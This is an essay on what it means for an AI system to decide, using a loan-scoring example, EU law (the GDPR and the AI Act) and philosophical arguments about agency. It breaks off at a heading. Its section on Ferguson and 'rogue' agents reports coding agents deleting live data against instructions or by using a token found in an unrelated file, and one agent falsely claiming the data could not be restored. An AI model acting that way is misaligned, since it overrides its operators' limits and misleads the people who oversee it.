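# Decisions by AI systems: what makes a choice the system's own, and what regulation requires

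## Learned systems, decisions and the rules that apply to them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions, or to help people make them, in fields such as lending, hiring, welfare and policing. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote. A growing share uses machine learning, in which a training procedure derives a program's settings from examples, and the newest systems are language models that carry out tasks for users. Courts, regulators and developers all say that such systems "decide", but they mean different things by it, and the differences affect whom a person can hold accountable for the result.

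For example, a woman applies online to her bank for an €8,000 loan. The bank puts her details through a model that an outside supplier trained on several years of past loans, and the model estimates a 19% chance that she will default. Bank policy is to refuse anyone above 15%, so a second piece of software marks the application "refuse". A clerk sees the mark and sends the standard letter.

Who decided to refuse her the loan? The clerk sent the letter but did not assess her application. The risk manager who set the 15% cutoff had never heard of her. The supplier's engineers could not have predicted her score, and the model that produced it contains nothing about refusing loans. "The bank" is a fair answer, and probably the one a lawyer would give, but it does not explain how the bank came to decide this when nobody who works there considered her case.

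### Written rules and learned components

The 15% threshold is a written rule. A person chose the number, could have chosen another, and can explain the choice. Anyone who knows the rule and the score can work out the result.

The score comes about differently. A very small scoring model might look like this:

z = −4 + 3d + 0.8m − 0.1y

Here d is the share of the applicant's income that goes to debt, m is the number of payments she missed in the past year, and y is her years in her current job. A second formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability of default. The applicant spends 35% of her income on debt, missed two payments and has been in her job for one year. That gives z = −1.45 and p of about 19%. If she had missed one payment instead of two, p would have been about 9.5% and the bank would have lent her the money.

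So the refusal depends on the figure 0.8, which nobody chose. The engineers began with arbitrary weights, ran the model on a past loan and compared its estimate p with the outcome r, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The training software then adjusted each weight slightly by the rule w ← w − η(p − r)x, where x is the input that the weight multiplies and η sets the size of the step. If the model had estimated a low risk for a borrower with many missed payments who then defaulted, the weight on missed payments went up. The software repeated this process across the whole loan book many times, until the estimates stopped improving. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training in this way. An output is anything a system produces, whether or not it counts as a decision.

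People chose the three inputs, the loans to train on and the measure of error, and those choices can do harm that nobody intended. The bank's records, for instance, cover repayment only by people it lent to, so they contain no evidence of whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. But no programmer chose the response to this particular woman. With three weights, an engineer can read off why she scored as she did, but a large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and reading them one by one explains very little.

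The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, draws its boundary in roughly the same place. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page describe an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and training data as data for "fitting its learnable parameters". Software that only executes a rule a person wrote does not infer in this sense, so it falls outside the law. The Act lists decisions among the outputs an AI system can generate, along with predictions, content and recommendations.

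### How a language model comes to act

A language model is a learned component on a much larger scale. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts those numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum is over all the tokens. The operator sets the temperature, T, and a low T concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

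That loop produces only text. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that send an email, search a database or move money. The model's input includes a description of each tool and the format for calling it. When the model outputs a call in that format, a separate hand-written program runs the function and adds the result to the input. The loop then resumes.

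Suppose the bank replaces the clerk with an agent that has three tools: one issues a refusal, one asks the applicant for a missing payslip, and one passes the file to a loan officer. When the agent must name a tool, the model gives the three options the values 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 0.5, they are about 98%, 2% and 0.2%. This example is much simplified, because a tool's name usually takes several tokens, and many models first write out a working text, the chain of thought, which shifts all the later probabilities. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it.

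The bank's staff wrote the instructions in the agent's input, but they did not write a rule for when a missing payslip should lead to a request and when to a refusal. The model's weights determine that, together with the file and the random draw.

The random draw is an awkward element of the agent's decision. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) describes four ways to arrange a machine's moral decisions: a person keeps control, designers build the decision into the surroundings (as with a smart highway that keeps its vehicles out of dilemmas), the machine does the moral reasoning itself, or the machine picks at random. She holds that the concepts of responsibility and accountability do not apply to the random arrangement. A sampled refusal does not quite fit that category, because her random mechanism is a way to avoid deliberately choosing between two wrongs, whereas the agent draws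 from probabilities that already heavily favor one outcome because of its training and the applicant's file. At a low temperature, the draw has little effect. At a temperature of 1, two applicants with identical files can be treated differently solely because of a random number.

### Four senses in which a choice can be a system's own

"The system decided" can mean at least four things. In the weakest, causal sense, the choice is the system's own because the system produced it. The scoring model meets this test for the 19%, and a thermostat meets it for switching on the heating.

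In the functional sense, a choice is the system's own if the system selected among options based on goals and information. The scoring model hardly qualifies, because it turns a file into a number and has no options to choose from. The agent fits the definition better, since it has three tools to choose from, information in the file and a task to complete, and its behaviour changes when any of these change. Philosophers disagree about whether the goal belongs to the agent or only to the bank.

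The authorial sense also requires that whoever makes a choice can answer for it. This involves giving the reasons that moved them, reconsidering when someone shows those reasons to be bad, and taking the blame when necessary. The clerk could do this if the bank had given them anything to decide, but the scoring model cannot. A language model will write a justification on request that can look very much like answering for a choice, but experiments are needed to tell whether the text reports what actually produced the action.

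Finally, a choice is a system's own in the legal sense if the law assigns it to the system. This depends more on legislatures and courts than on anything inside the system. The law already does this for companies, treating a valid board vote as the company's decision even though a company has no mind. EU law has not done the same for AI. Under the definitions that the European Commission reproduces, each party that bears the duties must be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", and a model is none of these.

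People often confuse the causal and authorial senses. Dignum separates them by using "responsibility" for being in charge or being the cause of an outcome, and "accountability" for answerability, blame and liability. She writes that the two mostly go together, but that a learning system that cannot explain its decision is responsible without being accountable. Many readers would use "responsible" for what she calls "accountable". The same confusion can arise at the bank. An employee who tells the applicant that "the system decided" is right about the cause, but she may well take it to mean that nobody at the bank has to answer for the refusal.

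Three views of AI decisions dominate the debate, and each takes its own position on the four senses.

| View | Causal | Functional | Authorial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems make no choices of their own | Accepts | Denies, or treats as a figure of speech | Denies | Wants the law to assign decisions to people and organisations |
| AI systems choose in a functional sense | Accepts | Affirms | Mostly denies or leaves open | Leaves open |
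| Law can assign a choice without settling the matter | Accepts, as a question of evidence | Sets aside | Sets aside | Affirms that the law may assign a decision wherever its purposes require |

Nobody disputes the causal column. Someone who denies that AI systems choose and someone who thinks they choose functionally could agree on every fact about the bank's agent, from its weights to the 84%. They disagree about whether that sort of selection should be called a choice when there is no subject making it. A defender of the legal view does not need to settle this, and can hold the bank responsible for its refusal either way. Causation still matters on the legal view, because a court can attribute a harm to the supplier's model only if it finds that the model contributed to it.

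### The two European laws

Two EU laws come up most often in these disputes. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs the handling of personal data. Its main duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. In the loan case, the bank is the controller and the applicant is the data subject. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Whether the clerk's small part in the refusal takes it outside Article 22 depends on how courts interpret "decision" and "solely".

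The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redesigning it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which included other amendments to the GDPR. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that by March 2026 a compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the redesign. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the move. The Council settled its position on 21 October, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the text was going into negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. Article 22 keeps its present wording until those talks produce a law.

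The AI Act works more like a product safety law. It bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and imposes few on most others. The provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its authority in a professional setting. In the loan case, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own model and used it under its own name would be both. The applicant is an affected person, a term the Act uses but leaves out of its definitions.

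Her case is in the high-risk class. Annex III of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page show that a score counts even if it only supports a human decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. It also counts when a credit agency runs the system and a separate lender uses the result. The agency is then the deployer, although the lender turns people down. A chatbot that helps applicants fill in the form is outside the class if it plays no part in the assessment.

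### When the AI Act's duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The high-risk duties, including human oversight, were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. According to its recitals, it did so because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The dates below come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

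| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
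| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An applicant whom the bank refuses in December 2026 therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR. The high-risk duties will not apply to the supplier or the bank for another year, and may not apply to this model even then. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the duties start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39 of the European Union regulation, one such unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A welfare office with an old scoring system must comply by August 2030, but a private bank with an equally old one has no deadline.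 The recital does not mention retraining. Banks periodically refit their scoring models on fresh loans, so whether they keep the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat new weights in an otherwise unchanged model as a change of design.

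## The view that AI systems make no choices of their own

People who hold this view would say that the bank's model chose nothing when it scored the loan applicant. It turned her file into a number, as a calculator might, and people at the supplier and the bank had made any choices earlier, when they picked the inputs, the past loans and the 15% cutoff. Some argue that AI systems lack something that choosing requires. Others worry more that companies will find it easier to escape blame if the public gets used to hearing that machines "decide". The two arguments often appear together, but they need different evidence, and one could be right even if the other were wrong.

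### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, makes the philosophical case in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026). It concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models, and it has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments takes intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
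3. An agent with both has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer models have neither, so they lack free will in that sense.
5. They are therefore not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the link between responsibility and commitment by contrasting two cases. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed herself to a course of action, and others can ask her to justify or disown it. Someone who injures a bystander during an epileptic seizure has caused the injury but has nothing to justify. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) reports a comparable requirement from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent unable to form normative judgments cannot be responsible.

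In the second step, "intentionality" is used in the philosophers' sense of being about something, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. In Keshet's example, a person sees a dog in a yard and thinks that there is a dog in the yard. Her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it is about the dog, is true or false, and means something to her whether or not anybody else interprets it. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer showing 22°C also seems to be about something, but when its reading is wrong, it is faulty, not mistaken. Its intentionality is derived, because all of its meaning comes from the people who made it and use it.

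A person who makes a promise understands it as hers, can tell later whether she kept it, and can own up to breaking it. A system with only derived intentionality can print a sentence that everyone reads as a promise, but on Keshet's account it has no standpoint from which to promise anything.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Keshet argues from the way transformers predict the next token using patterns in human text. He adds two older arguments. John Searle held that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough to understand them. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. Many models now also take in images and sound, but Keshet answers that they still rely on text and often describe things that are not in the picture. This is good evidence that their grounding is poor, but weaker evidence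 that they have none, since grounding can be unreliable without being absent.

He treats reasoning models the same way. A model may write out several solutions and keep the most frequent one, but the same mechanism produces both the working and the answer. The selection is based on likelihood, consistency or an outside score, and in his view the model never recognises anything as a reason.

Keshet's argument lacks a test for intrinsic intentionality. He stays neutral on what produces it and allows that a physical system could have it. His two clear cases are a person, who has it, and a thermometer, which does not. A model that labels a photograph "dog in yard" is more complicated than a thermometer and very different from a person, and these examples alone are not enough to determine whether it has intrinsic intentionality.

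### Why a random draw is not a choice

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt, but Keshet argues that this randomness makes the outputs unpredictable without making them the model's own choices. On this view, an action is free because the agent can claim it as its own, and randomness does not give the agent that ability.

He is right about this. If the draw leads the bank's agent to refuse one applicant and ask her twin for a payslip, no person or system considered the difference between them.

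The argument about sampling refutes one bad case for machine choice but not the better ones, so it proves less than the paper's title suggests. If the operator makes the software always take the most probable token, which Keshet lists among the sampling strategies, there is no random draw. The agent still refuses some applicants and asks others for documents. Any selecting happens when the model computes a value for each option from the file. If that computation does not amount to a choice, removing the draw will not make it one. If it does, a random draw at the end does not cancel it, just as a woman who tosses a coin between two flats has still chosen her shortlist.

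### Keshet's replies to his critics

One of the four objections Keshet answers in an appendix comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which counts a system as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires is a fruitful way to predict it. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system does not show what the system is. This reply works against anyone who would blame the bank's agent merely because "it wants to close the file" predicts its next step, since a chess program would pass the same test. Against Dennett, however, it assumes what is in dispute, because he denied that even people have intrinsic intentionality. He thought natural selection gave human mental states their meaning, much as designers give meaning to a machine's states. The dog example relies on an intuition that Dennett had already rejected.

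Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a silicon system could have beliefs if its parts were organised in the right way. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because their theory is about internal organisation. A giant table of stored answers could match a person's outputs, and few functionalists would credit it with beliefs. Keshet also says that functional organisation is not enough without intrinsic significance, but functionalists think significance consists in having the right organisation. His reply therefore does not refute functionalism, but his opponents still have to show that transformers have the right organisation, which functionalism by itself gives no reason to think.

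Keshet's answer to compatibilism partly succeeds. Compatibilists think that people can be free even if prior causes fix everything they do, provided those causes work through a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet says his account is compatible with this, although his opening definition, which draws on Sartre, requires control "not reducible to external causation alone". He then argues that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour.

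An agent's behaviour can be both statistical and responsive to reasons. "Statistical" describes how the behaviour came about, while reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to act differently when the reasons change. Someone could test the bank's agent for this capacity by adding a note to the file that the applicant's payroll office is closed until Monday, then checking whether the agent asks for the payslip later instead of refusing her. If it made sensible changes of this kind across many unfamiliar cases, calling it statistical would not show that it ignored reasons. Keshet's argument about ownership is stronger. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the compatibilists he cites, also require that people take responsibility for the mechanism that produces their actions, and no number of sensible changes would show that the agent does this.

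The last objection is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet points out that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and he says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. That is too strong, because a model given both passages at once can write a reconciliation. He could make the same point with the weaker claim that the model might not follow that reconciliation the next time someone runs it.

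### Training on sampled outputs

Keshet says that developers use sampling only when the finished model runs, not in training. He describes the model as learning to predict the next token of a human text, always given the true preceding tokens and never its own. This is accurate for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but not for reinforcement learning, which developers of current models commonly use afterwards. In that stage, the model generates outputs by sampling, a person or a program scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

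The bank's agent can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that during training the draw lands on the payslip request, which had a probability of 11%, and the grader gives it a score R of 1. A simple version of the update is:

z(i) ← z(i) + ηR(d(i) − p(i))

Here d(i) is 1 for the action drawn and 0 for the others, and η is the size of the step. If η is 1, the agent's values of 4 for a refusal, 2 for the payslip request and 1 for passing the file on become about 3.16, 2.89 and 0.96. The probability of a refusal falls from 84% to 53%, and that of a payslip request rises from 11% to 41%. If the agent had drawn a refusal and it had scored zero, the values would not have changed. Real training changes the weights that produce these values, in much smaller steps and over many draws, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

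This weakens the support for Keshet's fourth step. He argues that models learn without generating anything or correcting their own output, and that their training objective captures only regularities in language. But when a model is trained by attempting mathematics or programming problems, a proof checker or software tests score its answers, so the objective depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether people tend to write that way. If the training also lets the model run code and see the result, its symbols are no longer defined only by other symbols.

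The rest of the argument does not depend on how developers train models. A rewarded draw is still a draw, so sampling remains different from choosing. Nor does reward create ownership. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write "that was my mistake" without making it answerable for anything, and because developers pick the grader, Keshet could say that the model's goals are as derived as the thermometer's reading. (Parents and evolution shape human goals too, so he would need to say why that case differs.)

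The conclusion about responsibility therefore holds only in a weaker form. Nobody has shown that a language model can bear a commitment, which is a good reason not to blame one, but Keshet has not shown that the architecture makes bearing one impossible. He also never defines choosing apart from responsibility. His argument counts against choice in the authorial sense, where the chooser can answer for what it did, but leaves open whether the bank's agent selects among options in the functional sense.

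### Bryson's tool argument

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, reaches the same conclusion about responsibility without relying on a theory of intentionality. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), where "slaves" means servants that people own rather than enslaved people, she starts from the fact that people design, make, own and operate robots. They set a robot's goals directly, by specifying its intelligence, or by specifying how it acquires that intelligence. Even goals set indirectly originate in someone's deliberate decision.

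She then applies the ordinary rule for tools. Damage is normally the operator's fault, but if bad manufacturing caused it, the company that made the tool may be at fault. Blaming the robot would be like blaming a few privates for the abuses at Abu Ghraib and ignoring the chain of command.

Dennett argued that it is safer to be generous in treating things as agents, because wrongly dismissing a sentient being would be very bad. Bryson answers that generosity also has drawbacks. Her example is an unstaffed railway station where the six o'clock train fails to stop on a Sunday morning. A member of staff would have apologised and found a taxi to the airport. With only machines there, the company's responsibility is limited to what the machines can do, and the company decides how much to spend on them.

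In her 2026 keynote, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson says that the moral agents of a society assign responsibility to one another to keep that society going. She argues that this presupposes a relation between peers, and that robots are not peers. Her reasons are partly about vulnerability. She groups many corporations with most humans, because they can follow the law and have something to lose. She groups shell companies with "intelligent law systems", which might follow the law but have nothing at stake. She had drawn this comparison before. *Piercing the AI veil* (2025) repeats a line from a paper she wrote with two lawyers, that AI legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company".

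The argument also covers learned components. Nobody at the supplier chose the weight of 0.8 on missed payments, but people chose to train a model and to lend by it, and Bryson's third and most indirect route covers those choices. The argument is less helpful in dividing the blame. People know roughly what misuse and a manufacturing defect look like in a hammer, but a scoring model that is accurate on average and wrong about one applicant fits neither description well. The applicant can conclude from the tool rule that a human is responsible, but not whether to look for that person at the bank or at the supplier.

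### Ferguson on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken up the tool argument. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about OpenAI telling Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government website. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, reports that Ferguson said he would go on resisting the idea that agents break loose or have "wills and desires of their own". Ferguson said the man who wielded the hammer should bear the consequences. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, takes him to mean that companies use humanlike language to shield themselves from liability. That wording is the columnist's, but it is a fair reading of the speech.

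The remarks indicate how the agency may enforce existing law but do not change it. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court holding supports them.

Ferguson also claimed that in many of the cases where companies said an agent had escaped their control, the audit trails showed that somebody had told it to do what it did. That may be true of the incidents he had in mind, but it is not true of every incident. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that wiped a database of records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze in 2025, despite explicit instructions not to touch production data. The agent then output a false statement that nobody could restore the data.

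Brinsa describes a similar case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live data, all in about nine seconds. The company's written rules forbade this, but the token allowed it and the cloud platform required no confirmation.

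So Ferguson's image of a person swinging a hammer does not quite fit the PocketOS case. People did leave a powerful token within the agent's reach, and his conclusion holds if people are responsible for the access they allow an agent as well as for their instructions. But fewer cases would then be as simple as he suggests, because an investigator would have to ask who granted the access, who could have limited it, and what each of them knew.

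Calling AI systems tools can also put blame on the wrong person. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a billing service, deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Medsker and Virmani report that Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. In Ferguson's terms, the engineer was holding the hammer, but nobody could have stepped in before the agent finished. A company that sells agents has reason to call them tools when it would rather blame the customer, and rogue when it would rather blame the software.

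The tool argument also does little to establish liability where the law requires intent. In Senate subcommittee testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agrees that agents are not independent of their creators but doubts that hacking law covers what they do. The main federal statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. If the software has no intentions and nobody at the company intended the access, the statute may apply to no one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts share this worry while the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe.

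### Not choosing and not saying so

Whether AI systems choose is a separate question from whether people should say that they do. Bryson makes this distinction at the start of her 2010 chapter, where she separates what is accurate from what is appropriate. She concludes that robots are not moral agents and that people who call them moral agents are shirking their own responsibility. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she relies on the question of what is appropriate. She argues that no one can discover whether AI should be treated as a moral agent, because societies construct both their ethical systems and their machines.

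She also concedes more than most people on her side. She writes that an autonomous robot by definition has its own motivational structure and decision mechanisms, although people choose the motivations and design the mechanisms. This comes close to saying that robots choose in the functional sense, yet she still insists that nobody should describe machines as making ethical decisions. Keshet holds nearly the reverse position. He denies that models are agents but accepts that treating them as if they had beliefs can help people predict what they will do.

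The distinction affects what would count as evidence. Experiments showing that a language model weighs options much as people do would weaken Keshet's case but not Bryson's practical advice. If talk of machine decisions turned out to help companies avoid responsibility, that would be a reason to change how people talk, but not evidence about what happens inside a model.

People argue about the effect of language with more confidence than the evidence supports. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr asserts in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that humanising these systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. Companies tried to do so in the incidents above, with mixed success. A Canadian tribunal, for example, rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In a pilot study mentioned in Bryson's keynote slides, transparency about how a humanoid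 robot worked made people see it as less autonomous and more under human control, regardless of how humanlike they found it. A pilot study is limited evidence, but this one suggests that showing people who controls a machine may matter more than the verbs used to describe it.

Those verbs are hard to avoid in any case. Medsker and Virmani argue that "autonomous" confuses running without step-by-step prompts with giving oneself moral law in Kant's sense, which they say no current AI system can do. Yet a few pages later they themselves write that the Replit agent "lied". They also propose, more practically, that any incident report that lists "autonomous behavior" as a cause should also name the human decisions that gave the system its permissions. The bank's refusal letter could similarly give the model's estimate, the bank's cutoff and the name of whoever set that cutoff.

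## The view that AI systems choose in a functional sense

Bryson grants that an autonomous robot has its own decision mechanisms, and the functional view starts from there. Its defenders hold that a system chooses if it selects among options in the light of goals and information, whatever it is made of and whoever gave it the goals. Christian List, a philosopher who has also written on the agency of corporations, defends a version of this view. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he argues that some could. List uses "free will" in a modest sense, and most of his argument is about choice, so his claim is less bold than it sounds when compared with saying that the bank's agent chose to refuse a loan.

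### Dennett's intentional stance

List builds on the intentional stance, which Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), but this would take far too long. She could also predict it from the program, assuming that each part works as designed (the design stance). Or she could work out the best move for a player who wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expect the computer to make it (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope against the top programs of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

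The intentional stance is convenient, but its predictions can easily fail because it assumes that the machine is well designed as well as in working order. Staff at the bank might predict that their agent will ask for a missing payslip, since its task is to complete the file. If the agent rejects the applicant instead, the staff may have misjudged its goal or what information it had, or the agent may not behave rationally enough for the stance to work.

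Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not say that a chess computer, which fits this definition, really has beliefs. He regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer and the physical stance when she repairs it.

List can answer Keshet's objection to the stance without relying on Dennett's definition. He holds that if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that it is one. Physicists believe in gravity for the same kind of reason, because theories that include it explain how things move. The evidence can mislead, so a system may turn out not to be an agent even if treating it as one explains its behaviour well.

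### List's three conditions

On List's account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does.

An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List's definitions of both are minimal. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. Neither has to be conscious. One objection is that a language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests that no stable belief lies behind its answers. List replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate internal representation of the world helps a model predict text, so training may produce belief-like states as a by-product. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language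 models encode places and dates in ways that remain consistent across different prompts. This is good evidence that the models represent facts about the world, but it does not show that these representations guide action.

The second condition looks hard for a computer to meet. If the bank runs its agent without randomness, the same file always produces the same action, so it is unclear in what sense the agent could have asked for the payslip. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the exact state of every circuit, only one next step is possible. A description of the agent is coarser and might mention only a file with a missing payslip, an instruction to process it and three tools. Many exact states fit that description, and some lead to a refusal and others to a request for the payslip.

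List thinks that choice should be judged at the coarser level, because that is where we explain choices. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party has to assume that the voter could have chosen another. The brain is also a collection of mechanisms, so anyone who rules out choice in a computer because its circuits allow only one outcome would have to rule it out in people too if their neurons turned out to work the same way.

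This argument is good at removing a double standard, but less good at showing that the alternatives are real. An onlooker may not know whether a coin under a cup landed heads or tails, but that does not give the coin a choice. List would reply that descriptions of agents do more than record an observer's ignorance, because they explain behaviour that would be unintelligible from circuit states alone. A reader who doubts that the bank's agent needs this kind of explanation will also doubt that its alternatives are real. Some philosophers do not think responsibility requires real alternatives. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes regulative control, which involves real alternatives, from guidance control, which does not, and argues that only guidance control is necessary for responsibility.

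On List's account, an agent can choose even when its choice is predictable. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but the choice is still his. By the same reasoning, an agent that refuses 98% of similar applicants can still be choosing.

Causal control requires that the system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to do so, but would still have raised it if he had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The precise pattern of firing neurons is a worse explanation, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm. The matching claim about the bank's agent would be that it asks for a payslip when, and only when, some internal state represents the payslip as missing. Engineers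 can test this kind of claim by changing that state and watching what the agent does.

List also argues that developers should want systems like this, because people usually ask why a system did one thing instead of another, and they can follow an answer that cites its goals and information. This argument is not evidence that the bank already has such a system.

On this account, the chooser is the whole system, not the computer it runs on. In the loan case, the system would be the model together with its instructions and tools. Because such a system may do nothing until somebody prompts it, the philosopher Sven Nyholm sees human–robot collaboration where others see a machine acting on its own. List accepts that many systems are passive between tasks but compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant.

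### Testing whether a system would have adapted

List does not say how to measure whether an agent-level explanation is good. Researchers at DeepMind and several British universities have proposed two formal tests that could help.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would have adopted a different policy, or rule for acting, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

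Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Its position (X) affects whether it gets the cheese (U), which is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The causal graph has one line for these events and one for the rules behind them:

D → X → U

rule for X → rule for D ← rule for U

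If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it heads left, the chance is 30%. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, the two chances swap and a mouse that wants cheese starts heading left. It would also switch if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. The two arrows into the rule for D represent these reactions, which mark D as a decision.

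In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it had adapted only as a means to its goal of getting the cheese.

The bank's scoring model fails this test on its own but passes when considered together with the process that trained it. The model outputs an estimate, and the training software compares it with what the borrower did, so the graph runs from the estimate to the error. Suppose the supplier had recorded repaid loans as 1 and defaults as 0, the reverse of the original coding. Training would then have reversed the sign of every weight, giving z = 4 − 3d − 0.8m + 0.1y, because those weights would now minimize the error. But relabelling the loans after training would not change the finished model, whose weights are fixed, and it would still output 19% for the applicant. Kenton and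 colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where they count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

The test can also show what the training process aims at. Suppose the bank reversed its lending rule and began to refuse everyone below 15%. Training on the same past loans would give the same weights, because the bank's use of the estimates does not affect the error. The process is an agent with respect to accurate estimates, but refusing people is not one of its goals. It is therefore wrong to say of the scoring model that "the AI chose to refuse her", because the part that adapts is the training process, and it does not adapt to refusals.

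The bank's language-model agent is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed too, but its input describes what each tool does. If the staff swapped the functions of two tools and updated the descriptions, a competent model would call the other tool. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because they usually adapt when told that their actions now have different effects, and the bank's agent could meet that standard without retraining. It would fail if nobody updated the descriptions, but a clerk would also fail at first if somebody rewired the clerk's buttons without saying so.

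The results depend on which variables the researchers include. If they left out the cheese and recorded only the mouse's position, the procedure would label the position as the mouse's goal. The procedure's guarantee of a correct graph also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, which neither mice nor language models do.

### Comparing an agent with a device

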